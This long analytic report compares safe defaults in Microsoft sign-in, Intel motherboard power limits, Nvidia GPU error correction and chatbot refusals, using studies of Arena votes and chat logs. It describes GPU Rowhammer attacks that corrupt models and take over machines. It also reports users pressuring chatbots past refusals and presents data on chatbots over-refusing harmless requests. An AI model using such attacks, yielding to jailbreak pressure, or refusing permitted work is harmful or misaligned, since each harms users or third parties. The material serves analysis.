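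Other differences could make the default look less effective than it was. Small organisations often have no security staff, and Weinert describes them as the most vulnerable. Many organisations without security defaults had set up Conditional Access, so the comparison group included some of the best-protected customers. It isn't clear which of these biases is larger.

The security defaults package probably prevented some attacks, because a stolen password is much less useful when the attacker also needs the owner's phone. But the package also blocked older sign-in methods, so even a perfect estimate of its effect wouldn't isolate the effect of multifactor sign-in. Microsoft could have measured the effect of the whole package by randomly choosing which eligible organisations received it first and comparing them with those still waiting.

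### Whether users would leave for a looser rival

Almost none of these studies offered people a competing product with looser settings. Participants in Ofcom's trials couldn't move to another social network, and an organisation that disliked security defaults could turn them off without leaving Microsoft. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether a safe default makes a vendor lose customers.

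Microsoft's consumer accounts offer some evidence on whether stricter security requirements drive customers away. In 2013, the company began requiring everyone with an account for services such as Outlook.com and Xbox to add a second way of proving their identity. People who hadn't done so within 60 days couldn't sign in until they did. Many teams at Microsoft feared customers would hate this, but the company says the share who stayed rose by more than 5%. Weinert's 2020 post gives an increase of more than 10% between 2014 and 2019.

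These are before-and-after figures from the company that made the change, and customers may have stayed for other reasons. The requirement also obviously benefited the people it inconvenienced. Previously, only 16% of those who forgot their passwords got back into their accounts, and afterwards more than 90% did so without help. Customers might have reacted differently to a rule that mainly protected strangers. Giving up an email address that friends and banks know is also harder than trying another coding agent.

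An experiment on search engines comes closer to a choice between competing products. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer assigned participants to 15 conditions on computers and iPhones. In one, people ran a small program that made DuckDuckGo the default search engine on their phones. In others, they chose from a list, sometimes with Google at the bottom or missing. The researchers used exported Safari histories to see which search engines people used, and checked again after a delay to see whether any change had lasted.

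Participants could return to Google at any time, so anyone who kept DuckDuckGo did so despite having a familiar alternative. Kandula and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the design, and they gave no results. Participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers asked some of them to keep the new search engine for at least seven days, so the results for that group will partly reflect compliance with instructions. Search engines differ in quality as well as privacy, so a return to Google wouldn't necessarily mean that someone preferred looser settings.

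Vendors can also abandon safe defaults that users would have kept. According to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* (2026), Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have shifted from protecting children by default towards tools such as parental controls, which families have to set up themselves. Ofcom's trials can't show why companies do this, because the researchers chose the defaults and had no revenue to lose.

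## Processors and motherboards sold with their safety limits raised

Makers of motherboards for Intel's fastest desktop processors raised the power limit, a safety setting that caps how much electrical power a processor may draw, before selling the boards. Intel recommends limits, but the motherboard maker writes the firmware, which sets the limits the processor runs under. Firmware is the built-in software that starts the computer and configures its parts. In 2024, after many of these processors had started crashing, Intel asked motherboard makers to return to its recommended settings.

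### Who decides how much power a processor draws

Intel's datasheet for the Core i9-14900K, its top desktop chip at the time, gives a sustained power limit of 125 W and a peak limit of 253 W. The processor can draw up to the peak limit for a short time under heavy load before it has to return to the sustained limit. The datasheet also includes an "Extreme" configuration that sets both limits to 253 W. TechSpot, a hardware review site that had criticised Intel's loose power specifications for years, wasn't sure which configuration applied to this chip.

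Board makers could go much further than either. In an interview four years before the crashes became news, the journalist Ian Cutress asked Intel's Guy Therien about boards that set the peak limit at 999 W for 4,096 seconds, which in effect removed the limit for over an hour. Therien said these boards were still within Intel's specification. Intel counted a board as out of specification only if it made a change that required the processor's overclocking setting, such as running the chip above its rated clock speeds.

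Most of the boards TechSpot compared for these chips had no effective power limit. MSI's let the Core i9 draw about 320 to 350 W in long tasks that used every core. Gigabyte set a sustained limit of 280 W. ASRock removed the limit on one model and kept 253 W on another, while every Asus board in the comparison kept to 253 W. *In Light of Stability Concerns, Intel Issues Request to Motherboards Vendors* (Bonshor and Smith, 2024) reports higher power draw in an especially demanding test, with 415 W on an MSI board and 375 W on an ASRock board, both at their default settings.

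### Why board makers raised the limits

Motherboards for the same processor do much the same job, so their makers struggle to stand out. According to Bonshor and Smith, a higher default power limit lets a maker claim better performance than its rivals, which helps the board in reviews. Their publication, AnandTech, first described similar competition among board makers in 2012.

A low limit could also make a good board look like a bad one. Some budget boards had such weak power circuits that they held the Core i9 to 3.75 GHz, while other boards reached 5.6 GHz. A buyer can't tell from a benchmark chart alone whether a board is slow because its maker set a cautious limit or saved money on components.

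TechSpot argued that Intel tolerated the missing limits because faster results also helped Intel compete with AMD, its main rival, in gaming benchmarks. Intel could publish a cautious limit while reviewers tested its processors without one.

Asus kept to 253 W, so competition didn't push every maker equally far. Without sales figures for each board, we can't tell whether Asus lost customers as a result. Power was only one of several settings that mattered. Bonshor and Smith wrote that none of the vendors whose boards they had used followed all of Intel's suggested values, and that several boards greatly exceeded the recommended maximum current of 400 amps.

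### The crashes and the "Baseline" profiles

Intel first acknowledged reports of unstable 13th and 14th generation processors on 27 February 2024. Games were crashing on expensive new computers. Nvidia, which made the graphics cards in many of them, told customers that the Intel processor was causing the crashes and recommended running it more slowly.

In late April, Intel wrote to its partners that boards often switched off features meant to protect the processor from long periods of high voltage and speed. It asked them to ship a default profile that matched its recommended settings and to warn users who turned on overclocking features. Intel told Bonshor and Smith that it wasn't blaming the board makers. TechSpot disagreed and cited the Therien interview as proof that Intel had approved of the practice.

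Asus and Gigabyte soon released firmware with an "Intel Baseline Profile". On Asus boards it was the first option in the tuning menu, but Gigabyte's users had to go through several menus to find it. On high-end boards, the raised limits were still the default at the end of April. Users kept those limits unless they read about the problem, installed the new firmware and chose the profile.

The two companies also chose different power limits for the profile. Asus set both the sustained and peak limits to 253 W. Gigabyte set the sustained limit to 125 W and the peak to 188 W, which is 65 W below the peak in Intel's datasheet.

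*Intel Issues Official Statement Regarding 14th and 13th Gen Instability* (Bonshor, 2024) reports that Intel objected to the profiles on 8 May. The company said they were not its "Default Settings" and seemed to come from earlier guidance on what different grades of board could deliver. It didn't want makers to use the Baseline limits on boards capable of more, and recommended the highest power profile each board could support, with the protective features on and the current no higher than 400 amps. So Intel wanted its safeguards back, but it also thought some board makers had become too cautious.

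### What the lower limits cost

TechSpot tested the Core i9-14900K with both Baseline profiles and compared the results with an MSI board that had no power limit.

| Board and setting | Sustained limit | Peak limit | Change in Cinebench score, all cores | Change in *Hogwarts Legacy* frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI, no limits | None | None | Reference | Reference |
| Asus, Baseline | 253 W | 253 W | −9% | −5% |
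| Gigabyte, Baseline | 125 W | 188 W | −25% | −11% |

Cinebench keeps every core busy, so a power limit affects it more than it affects most games. In the games TechSpot tested, the Asus board was about 1% to 7% slower than the MSI board, and the Gigabyte board was about 3% to 14% slower. The Asus board scored 9% lower in Cinebench but used 19% less power.

These figures overstate what some owners lost by switching to the profile. The Asus board already had a 253 W limit before the update, so its owners may have noticed very little. The Gigabyte board had a 280 W limit rather than an unlimited setting. The test also used a different board for each result, so some of the gap could come from differences between the boards.

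Small losses could still change a processor's place in the rankings. In *Baldur's Gate 3*, a loss of 5% to 6% left Intel's flagship only 2% ahead of a much cheaper Intel chip running without limits. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the flagship fell behind another cheap Intel chip and most of AMD's current range when it ran on the Gigabyte profile, though 143 frames per second is still fast enough for most players. In some games, frame rates dropped more in the slowest moments than on average. In *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor*, the average frame rate fell by 11% on the Gigabyte board, and the frame rate in the slowest 1% of frames fell by 20%.

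### Intel's own code was part of the cause

In April, the raised limits looked like the obvious explanation. Intel had noticed that most reports came from users of boards that allow overclocking, but this was weak evidence because people who buy the fastest processors tend to put them in these boards anyway.

By the end of July, Intel was also blaming its own microcode, the low-level code inside the processor that Intel can update after sale. According to Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*, the company's analysis of returned chips confirmed that a faulty microcode algorithm had been requesting the wrong voltage. An update in August limited requests above 1.55 volts. Intel described the update as a preventive measure for processors that weren't yet showing symptoms.

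A fuller explanation came from Hannaford, in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*. High voltage and temperature prematurely aged a circuit that helps keep the processor's operations in time. The chip then needed more voltage than before to work properly, and crashed when it didn't get it. Hannaford, Intel's communications manager, listed four ways this could happen:

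1. The motherboard's power settings exceeded Intel's guidance.
2. Microcode let Core i9 chips keep running at high speeds when they were already hot.
3. Microcode requested high voltages too often and for too long.
4. Microcode and motherboard firmware requested too much voltage, especially when the computer was idle or doing light work.

Intel's microcode is involved in three of the four causes, but Hannaford didn't say how much damage each had done, so the microcode's share of the failures can't be worked out from that count. The fourth cause, excess voltage in an idle processor, fits particularly poorly with the theory that board makers simply pushed the chips too hard. An idle processor draws far less than 125 W, so even Gigabyte's strict power limit would not have prevented the excess voltage.

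Digital Trends relayed a Hardware Times report that a Core i9 run only on the Baseline profile began crashing after two months, and that its replacement began crashing within a week. Two chips can't establish a failure rate, and something else may have been wrong with the computer, but cautious power settings didn't guarantee a reliable machine.

The corrections to the voltage requests also seem to have had almost no effect on speed. Intel compared its September 2024 microcode with the June version and found that any difference, in games or other software, was within the normal variation between runs. Intel ran the test itself, on its own reference board, and the test didn't cover any slowdown from restoring the power limits or from the June fix for hot chips. But if the result is right, much of the excess voltage was a defect that gave users no extra speed.

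Board makers therefore competed by removing a safeguard, which was one of the ways processors could be damaged. But if every maker had shipped Intel's limits from the start, many of the same chips would probably still have failed. The case is better evidence that competition loosens defaults than of how much harm those defaults did.

### A computer builder that kept the limits

Puget Systems builds and supports workstations, mostly for professional use. In its account of the Intel failures (Puget Systems, 2024), the company says it has distrusted motherboard defaults since 2017, when it found that boards were running all of a processor's cores at a speed Intel intended for only one. Publicity helped for a short time, but the practice returned. Puget has since tested and applied its own settings, which mostly follow Intel's and AMD's guidelines. It says these settings reduce speed in real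 work by 1% to 2%.

By August 2024, Puget was seeing five to seven Intel processors a month fail at customers' premises. This was above its historical average, but the company didn't consider it a huge problem. The failure rate for 14th generation chips was still well below that of Intel's 11th generation in 2021, and below that of AMD's Ryzen 5000 chips. Some game studios and cloud gaming companies, however, had reported that as many as half of their processors failed.

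Puget credits its power settings for the difference. They may well have helped, since the company paid close attention to voltage as well as power. But running game servers day and night strains a processor differently than editing video in an office, and companies with terrible failure rates are the most likely to talk about them. Puget also tests its machines before shipping them, so it catches some bad chips before they reach customers. And all the recent customer failures had come after at least six months, so many of the newer machines may have been too new to fail. A better test would have compared otherwise identical Puget machines with and without the cautious settings.

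Puget has more reason to be careful than a board maker. Intel told customers with a failing processor to contact the company that had built their computer or, if they had bought the processor separately, Intel itself. The board maker may lose some goodwill, but it doesn't normally replace the chip. Puget has to deal with failures in any machine still under its warranty, and it extended the warranty on affected processors to three years, even for customers who hadn't paid for longer coverage.

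The savings on repairs may still be smaller than the revenue lost by selling slower machines. Suppose a failure costs a builder $1,000 in parts, labour and shipping, and cautious settings prevent one failure in every 100 machines. The builder saves $10 per machine. If the machine sells for $4,000 and customers will pay 1% less for one that is 1% slower, the builder loses $40 in revenue per machine. These figures are hypothetical, but cautious settings are probably profitable mainly if customers don't notice such a small difference in speed, or if they will pay extra for a more reliable computer.

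Both seem plausible for Puget's customers. Someone who buys a finished workstation probably doesn't compare its motherboard with five others, and a crash can destroy a day's work. Puget also publishes failure data, which lets buyers see a benefit that speed tests don't measure. But Puget hasn't shown how much its caution adds to sales or profit, so its example proves only that a company can sell cautious settings, not that they are more profitable.

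Puget declined to adopt most of the new profiles that board makers released in 2024 because it found them too restrictive in some respects and not restrictive enough in others.

### Faster profiles from AMD and Intel

In August 2024, AMD launched two Ryzen 9000 processors, the 9600X and the 9700X, with a default power rating of 65 W, about 40% lower than the previous generation's. The FPS Review's *AMD Details Performance Fixes for Ryzen CPUs* (2024) describes the reception of the Ryzen 9000 series as a mix of praise, criticism and disappointment. Some users asked why AMD had given up performance when the new chips generally trailed Intel's in games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD boosts Zen 5 official warrantied TDP to 105W*.

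The following month, AMD (2024) announced that owners could raise the rating to 105 W in the motherboard's settings without losing their warranty. It said it had aimed for efficient performance but had heard from customers who would "always crave more power and more speed". Board makers had added the option before AMD endorsed it. The rating rises by 40 W, or 62%, and Tom's Hardware puts the performance gain at about 10% in software that uses many cores, with little improvement in games.

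AMD kept the default at 65 W, so a buyer who changed nothing still had the cautious setting. The change still looks like a partial retreat, because AMD responded quickly and mentioned customer demand in its explanation. The lower rating mainly reduced heat and electricity use and added little safety, because AMD said it had tested these processors at 105 W since their release.

Intel introduced a similar option for its Core Ultra 200S processors, which were slower in games than Intel's previous generation. The 200S Boost profile, available from April 2025, speeds up the memory and the connections between parts of the chip. Tom's Hardware measured an improvement of about 7% in games and compared the profile to AMD's 105 W option. Users have to select the profile themselves. Intel's three-year warranty still applies if they do, but Intel doesn't promise that the computer will be stable.

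| Part of the system | Default, original 200S chips | Default, later "Plus" chips | 200S Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fabric, which connects parts of the chip | 2.6 GHz | 3.0 GHz | Up to 3.2 GHz |
| Link between the chip's separate dies | 2.1 GHz | 3.0 GHz | Up to 3.2 GHz |
| Memory, in millions of transfers per second | 6,400 | 7,200 | Up to 8,000 |

The original chips kept their defaults, as AMD's did. But Intel's later "Plus" processors ship with much of the increase already applied, including half of the extra memory speed and about four fifths of the extra speed between dies. This is closer to moving away from conservative defaults, because people who never change the settings now get the faster configuration. It could equally be ordinary progress, if Intel found that the newer chips ran just as reliably at these speeds.

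200S Boost is also much less permissive than the boards of 2023. It has maximum voltages, and Intel will replace a boxed processor that fails while using it, which gives Intel a reason to set those maximums carefully. In this arrangement, the vendor keeps a cautious default for most buyers, gives reviewers and enthusiasts a faster mode to test, and accepts some of the risk itself. The arrangement works less well if the faster mode can damage something the warranty doesn't cover, such as parts made by other companies, which Intel excludes.

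### Error correction on Nvidia's graphics cards

In these processor cases, a failure usually hurt the person who had chosen the computer. Error-correcting memory on graphics cards can also protect other people. It stores extra information alongside the data so the hardware can repair a single wrong bit and detect two. Nvidia's RTX A6000, a professional card common in workstations and cloud servers, supports error correction, but it is normally off.

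Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in July 2025 why that might be dangerous. Their attack, *GPUHammer*, uses a known weakness called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and changes the bits there. On an A6000 GPU, the researchers changed one bit in an image-recognition model without direct access to the model's data, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%.

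Turning on error correction stopped the attack but used 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. *GPUHammer* describes these overheads as reasonable, but PC Perspective's *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards* (2025) noted that some users had reported losses of up to 50% and that even 10% would raise operating costs. Nvidia recommended error correction as a defence. A6000 owners can turn it on with a short command (The Hacker News, 2025).

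Many people rent these cards from companies that also make choices about error correction. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. The paper attributes this to error correction reducing speed and usable memory. That is a reasonable guess, since cloud providers advertise both, but the two providers gave no explanation.

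Lin and colleagues also showed that the danger was greater than it had seemed when these defaults were set. Their attack changed the tables that record which program may use which part of the card's memory. An ordinary user's program could then read other programs' data, steal cryptographic keys and eventually take control of the whole computer. A customer sharing a card could therefore attack another customer who had no say in how the provider had configured it. The attack also worked on single-user computers, whose users previously had less reason to give up speed for error correction.

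Nvidia has largely avoided the problem on its newer Hopper and Blackwell cards by building error correction into the memory chips and turning it on by default. Customers get the protection without having to know about Rowhammer, though PC Perspective says they can still turn it off. An attack that changes several bits in the same block can still defeat the correction.

Turning on error correction, the safer setting, may no longer be enough to protect the older cards. Both earlier attacks failed when it was on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The new attack, *GPUThor* (2026), produces so many errors that the hardware can't always repair them. It changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte with error correction off, and could still take control of an A6000, or crash it about once an hour, with error correction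 on. A cloud system can need up to 20 minutes to recover from each crash. The researchers couldn't test error correction on the A4000 and A5000 cards they had rented, because the provider didn't let customers turn it on.

In August 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, still told administrators to check that error correction was on wherever the hardware supported it. The advice remains sensible, because error correction blocks the two earlier attacks and the code for both is public. But turning it on may reduce speed by up to 10%, and it now offers considerably less protection than it seemed to in 2025.

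## What refusals cost a chatbot in votes and continued use

Votes on a website called Chatbot Arena show how users react when a chatbot refuses a request. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two models, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. When one model answers and the other refuses, the vote shows which reply the visitor preferred.

### How refusals do in votes

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons in which the user made a single request. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The categories include ethical refusals, which decline on grounds of safety, law or propriety, and technical refusals, which decline because the model can't do the task, such as when it lacks live data. They also include replies that raise an ethical concern but attempt the task anyway.

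| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won when the other reply was an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | Not applicable |
| Ethical concern, but attempts the task | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit but feel judged or patronised when a chatbot calls their request inappropriate. The many ties probably include cases where both models refused.

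Refusals were rare enough to have little effect on a typical model's overall win rate. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all replies. If each one lowers the chance of winning by 28 percentage points, a model that refuses at this rate loses about three-quarters of a point from its overall win rate. A model that refuses 10% of requests loses almost 3 points. Pasch's adjusted estimate, which accounts for the models involved and the length of their replies, is higher, about 37 points per refusal. Whether the lower win rate changes a model's ranking depends on how close its rivals are.

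Voters were slightly more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly risky. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for violent, hateful, sexual or illegal content, flagged 30% of the requests that drew an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11% of the votes on flagged requests and 7% on the rest. They did best on requests flagged for hate or illegal activity, winning 15% to 17%, but still lost at least twice as often as they won.

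### Why voters are not ordinary customers

Arena voters compare two replies side by side, so they can choose an answer already on the screen over a refusal, whereas a customer whose usual chatbot refuses has to find another one. Voters also have no subscription to cancel, and some may type a provocative request just to see what a model will do. Pasch points out that Arena voters chose to take part and may not represent other users.

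Some customers may want refusals. An employer who buys a chatbot for its staff may prefer one that won't write abusive messages. But neither the employer nor the people who would receive those messages vote, so the results leave out the employer's preference and any harm to third parties.

### How chat logs show whether people stop

A vendor could measure how refusals affect continued use by randomly answering some risky requests and refusing others, but this would mean deliberately giving some people answers it considers unsafe. Companies that build products on another vendor's model usually can't change its refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) looks for the same kind of comparison in existing logs.

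The method relies on the randomness in how language models choose their words, which means that a model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. It has four steps:

1. A language model labels the chatbot's first reply as a refusal or an answer.
2. Kireyev records whether the user then sends another message.
3. Software converts the user's first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and OpenAI's moderation tool adds a risk score. Kireyev keeps only messages with a score above 0.01, because harmless requests score almost zero.
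4. He compares conversations that began with a refusal with others that began with a very similar request and an answer.

One user asked GPT-4 Turbo for an episode based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which a character hypnotises her cousin to act like a dog. The same request appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and answered once.

Most requests don't repeat so neatly, so the main estimate also uses predictions. For each conversation, a statistical model predicts how likely the chatbot was to refuse (e) and how likely the user was to continue after an answer (m). Each conversation with a refusal contributes

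(Y − m) / p

and each conversation with an answer contributes

−[e / (1 − e)] × (Y − m) / p

Here Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 if they stopped, and p is the share of conversations with a refusal. The estimated effect of a refusal is the average of these contributions.

In one of the *Encanto* conversations with a refusal, the user stopped. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 0.293 and p was 0.163, so this conversation contributed about −1.8. The user who got an answer also stopped, although the predicted chance of continuing was 0.371. With e at 0.497, that conversation contributed about +2.2. This positive figure corrects for a prediction that was too optimistic for this request, so the refusal shouldn't be treated as the only cause when someone stops.

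The average over all 36,410 GPT-4 Turbo conversations was −0.134. A refusal therefore reduced the share of users who continued by 13.4 percentage points.

### What happened after a refusal

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a free demonstration site in 2023, and WildChat comes from a free site that offered OpenAI's models. Some models appeared in more than one sample, which made 19 combinations of model and sample. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. Refusals reduced continued use in seven of the thirteen and had no distinguishable effect in the other six.

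The table lists all seven losses and two of the six other results.

| Model and sample | Change in the share who continued, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky requests | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky requests | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky requests | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
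| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky requests | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky requests | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The losses are more similar when measured as a share of the users who would have continued after an answer. Figures from Kireyev's checks for labelling errors imply that about 10% of the GPT-4o users in the risky sample would have continued after an answer, while 7% continued after a refusal. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 31% and 21%. In both cases, about three in ten of the users who would have continued were lost because of a refusal. Across the seven losses, this share ranged from 24% to 51%.

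The six results without a distinguishable effect differ in how large a loss from refusals they rule out. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini is precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about a point, but the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain.

People who got a refusal from a model called Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than people who got an answer. When Kireyev controlled for what they had asked, the gap fell to 3 points, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply.

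The total effect on continued use also depends on how often a model refuses. In GPT-4o's general traffic, 540 of 14,848 conversations began with a risky request and a refusal. A 7.6-point drop in the continuation rate for those 540 means that refusals ended about 41 conversations early, or 0.3% of the total. The true share is somewhat higher, because this count excludes refusals of requests that scored near zero for risk. It would be much higher for a role-play app whose users often make risky requests.

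### Stopping a conversation and leaving a product

Kireyev measured whether someone sent another message in the same conversation. That is a long way from measuring cancelled accounts.

Some people who abandoned a conversation after a refusal were still using the site. One user gave GPT-4 Turbo the same request in two separate conversations within a month, abandoned the one where it refused, and continued the one where it answered. The method counts the abandoned conversation as a loss. Starting a new chat is an easy way to try again, and in the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs came from the same internet address. When Kireyev compared only pairs from different addresses, the losses for both versions of GPT-4 Turbo were at least as large. Refusals seem to end conversations, but we can't tell how many of those people came back.

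Some people who continued weren't satisfied either. Among those who wrote something after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. Empty messages explain much of the odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where refusals seemed to increase continued use. They made up 41% of the messages after a refusal in that sample, and they made the model reply again, often with the content it had just refused.

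Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. But those failures weren't safety refusals, and they may not have caused the departures.

The models are also old. Most date from 2023 or 2024, and the newest, GPT-4.1 mini, is from April 2025. Both sites were free and attracted enthusiasts and testers, so Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products. The loss per refusal falls steadily across the three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 to 9.8 points, but this isn't good evidence that people are getting used to refusals, because the confidence intervals overlap and the versions may have had different users.

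### Hidden differences that could bias the estimates

The method works only if conversations with refusals and those with answers don't differ in some other way that affects whether people continue. A request might contain signs of an attempted trick that the model responds to but the 1,024 numbers don't capture. The method will then overestimate how much refusals reduce continued use if people who try such tricks give up sooner than others, and underestimate it if they are more persistent.

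On the LMSYS site, users could also adjust how random the model's replies were, and the logs don't record their choices. People who change such settings may be more persistent than others. WildChat used the same settings for almost every conversation, so it doesn't have this problem.

Kireyev calculated how large an unmeasured difference between matched conversations would have to be to overturn each result. In four of the seven cases with a loss, it would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal. A smaller difference could overturn the other three. The size of the loss also depends on the method. For the March 2023 GPT-4, comparing closely matched requests gives a loss of 30.6 points instead of 17.4, while for the January 2024 GPT-4 Turbo it gives 3.8 instead of 9.8. The evidence that refusals made some people stop is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate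 of the loss.

### Whether partial help removes the cost

A chatbot can also give general information and leave out the dangerous details. To test how people react to this, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States. Each read eight requests, along with an innocent or malicious reason for making them, and rated a reply to each. The researchers had used GPT-4o to write five kinds of reply in advance:

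- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information
- partial help, with general information but no details that someone could act on
- a full answer

People preferred full answers, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. Flat refusals got the worst ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial help lowered these ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, but a vendor that gave full answers would still have had an advantage.

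This may overstate the benefit in real use. The partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. Participants rated them immediately and never had to rely on them. Someone who needed the information might be more annoyed to discover later that the chatbot had held something back, and might have preferred a clear refusal.

How a model refuses also seems to affect votes and continued use. In Pasch's data, replies that raised an ethical concern but attempted the task won 27% of votes against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Longer ethical refusals did better than shorter ones. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo logs, short refusals reduced continued use by 16.6 points and longer ones by 9.6. Neither study assigned the wording at random, so some of the difference may come from the requests.

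Explanations can also make users more satisfied when a chatbot doesn't answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examined a chatbot that admitted it couldn't answer, rather than one that refused for safety. When such replies were infrequent, an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people were still more satisfied with answers the chatbot had made up. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a chatbot should have answered.

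In 2025, vendors were making little use of partial help. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they used it less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six models of the kind developers use to score replies during training, and these often gave partial help the lowest score. Vendors may therefore have been able to make refusals less annoying without giving out any more dangerous information.

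### Whether vendors are refusing less

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often models refused over time when asked to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as the death penalty and gun policy. In September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the tested systems, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

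This doesn't show that GPT-5 was less safe. Repeating an encyclopedia page is usually harmless, so most of these refusals were probably over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests). Many had nothing to do with safety. GPT-4.1 refused 166 times in the first round of tests, and in 103 of those cases it cited the text's length, though it often repeated longer texts. The researchers later shortened such texts and tried again, but if the model refused again, they still counted it as a refusal. Part of the difference between the two models could therefore come from how they handle long texts.

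To find out whether a vendor has loosened its safety limits, we would need to give its old and new models both harmless and dangerous requests. If the new model refused less often only on harmless requests, the vendor would have corrected mistakes, but if it also refused less often on dangerous ones, the vendor would have loosened its limits. The Wikipedia test covers only harmless requests.

Refusals fell in some areas but rose in others. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues noticed that both changes, which OpenAI hadn't announced, coincided with political controversies, but they couldn't establish the cause.

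Politics may also explain some of the loosening. In February 2025, shortly after the US presidency changed hands, OpenAI announced that its policies would emphasize "intellectual freedom" more. In July, the new administration said it would buy only "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" language models. A vendor might reduce refusals to please the government rather than to keep customers from switching.

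The Wikipedia figures come from the APIs that developers use. Chat websites apply stricter moderation than APIs, according to Lipphardt et al. (2026), so ordinary users probably see more refusals than developers do. A website can also block a request or send it to another model, and a count of one model's refusals would not include these cases.

### How refusals affect competition

A rival that wants a model with different refusals can adapt an existing one instead of training from scratch. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three models that the company Nous Research built from models other companies had released. Training the smallest took 4,454 processor-hours, or about a day on the 192 Nvidia processors Nous used, not counting a second round to shorten its reasoning. Nous lets anyone download the models and calls them "neutrally-aligned", which suggests,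 but doesn't show, that they refuse less often on moral grounds.

Even so, more permissive models don't necessarily dominate the market. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to model which chatbots people would choose and how often they would make risky requests. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better answers and kept larger market shares. The proprietary models' strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, open-source models would lose this advantage and proprietary vendors could gain market share.

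In this model, a strict vendor loses part of the market and keeps the rest through quality. That is less alarming for safe defaults in general, but it means that the riskiest requests tend to go to the vendors with the fewest limits. The market shares are estimated from votes rather than sales, so they leave out price, habit and the difficulty of switching.

A strict vendor can correct over-refusals to win back some users without becoming less safe. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals followed requests that OpenAI's moderation tool hadn't flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably mistakes, though not all, because the tool can miss harmful requests.

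However, refusals lost heavily even when the tool had flagged the request, and Zheng's participants preferred full answers even when playing the role of someone with bad intentions. A vendor that adjusts its model to win votes therefore has a reason to remove justified refusals along with mistaken ones.

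## What safeguards cost frontier models in measured performance

In June 2026, Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that keep it from working on certain dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) but fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it. The two have the same training and the same price per word processed, so any difference in their scores on the same test must be due to the safeguards or chance.

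### What Fable blocks

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these two models, classifiers check Fable's traffic for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier AI. When they flag a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. API developers by default get a refusal and a reason for it, unless they have turned on the fallback to Opus.

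Ordinary customers can't turn the classifiers off, so these safeguards are stricter than a safe default.

### Scores with and without the safeguards

Anthropic has published a few scores for both versions of the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are their successors, released in September.

| Test | Mythos (fewer safeguards) | Fable (more safeguards) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, version 5 models | 95.5% | 95% | −0.5 |
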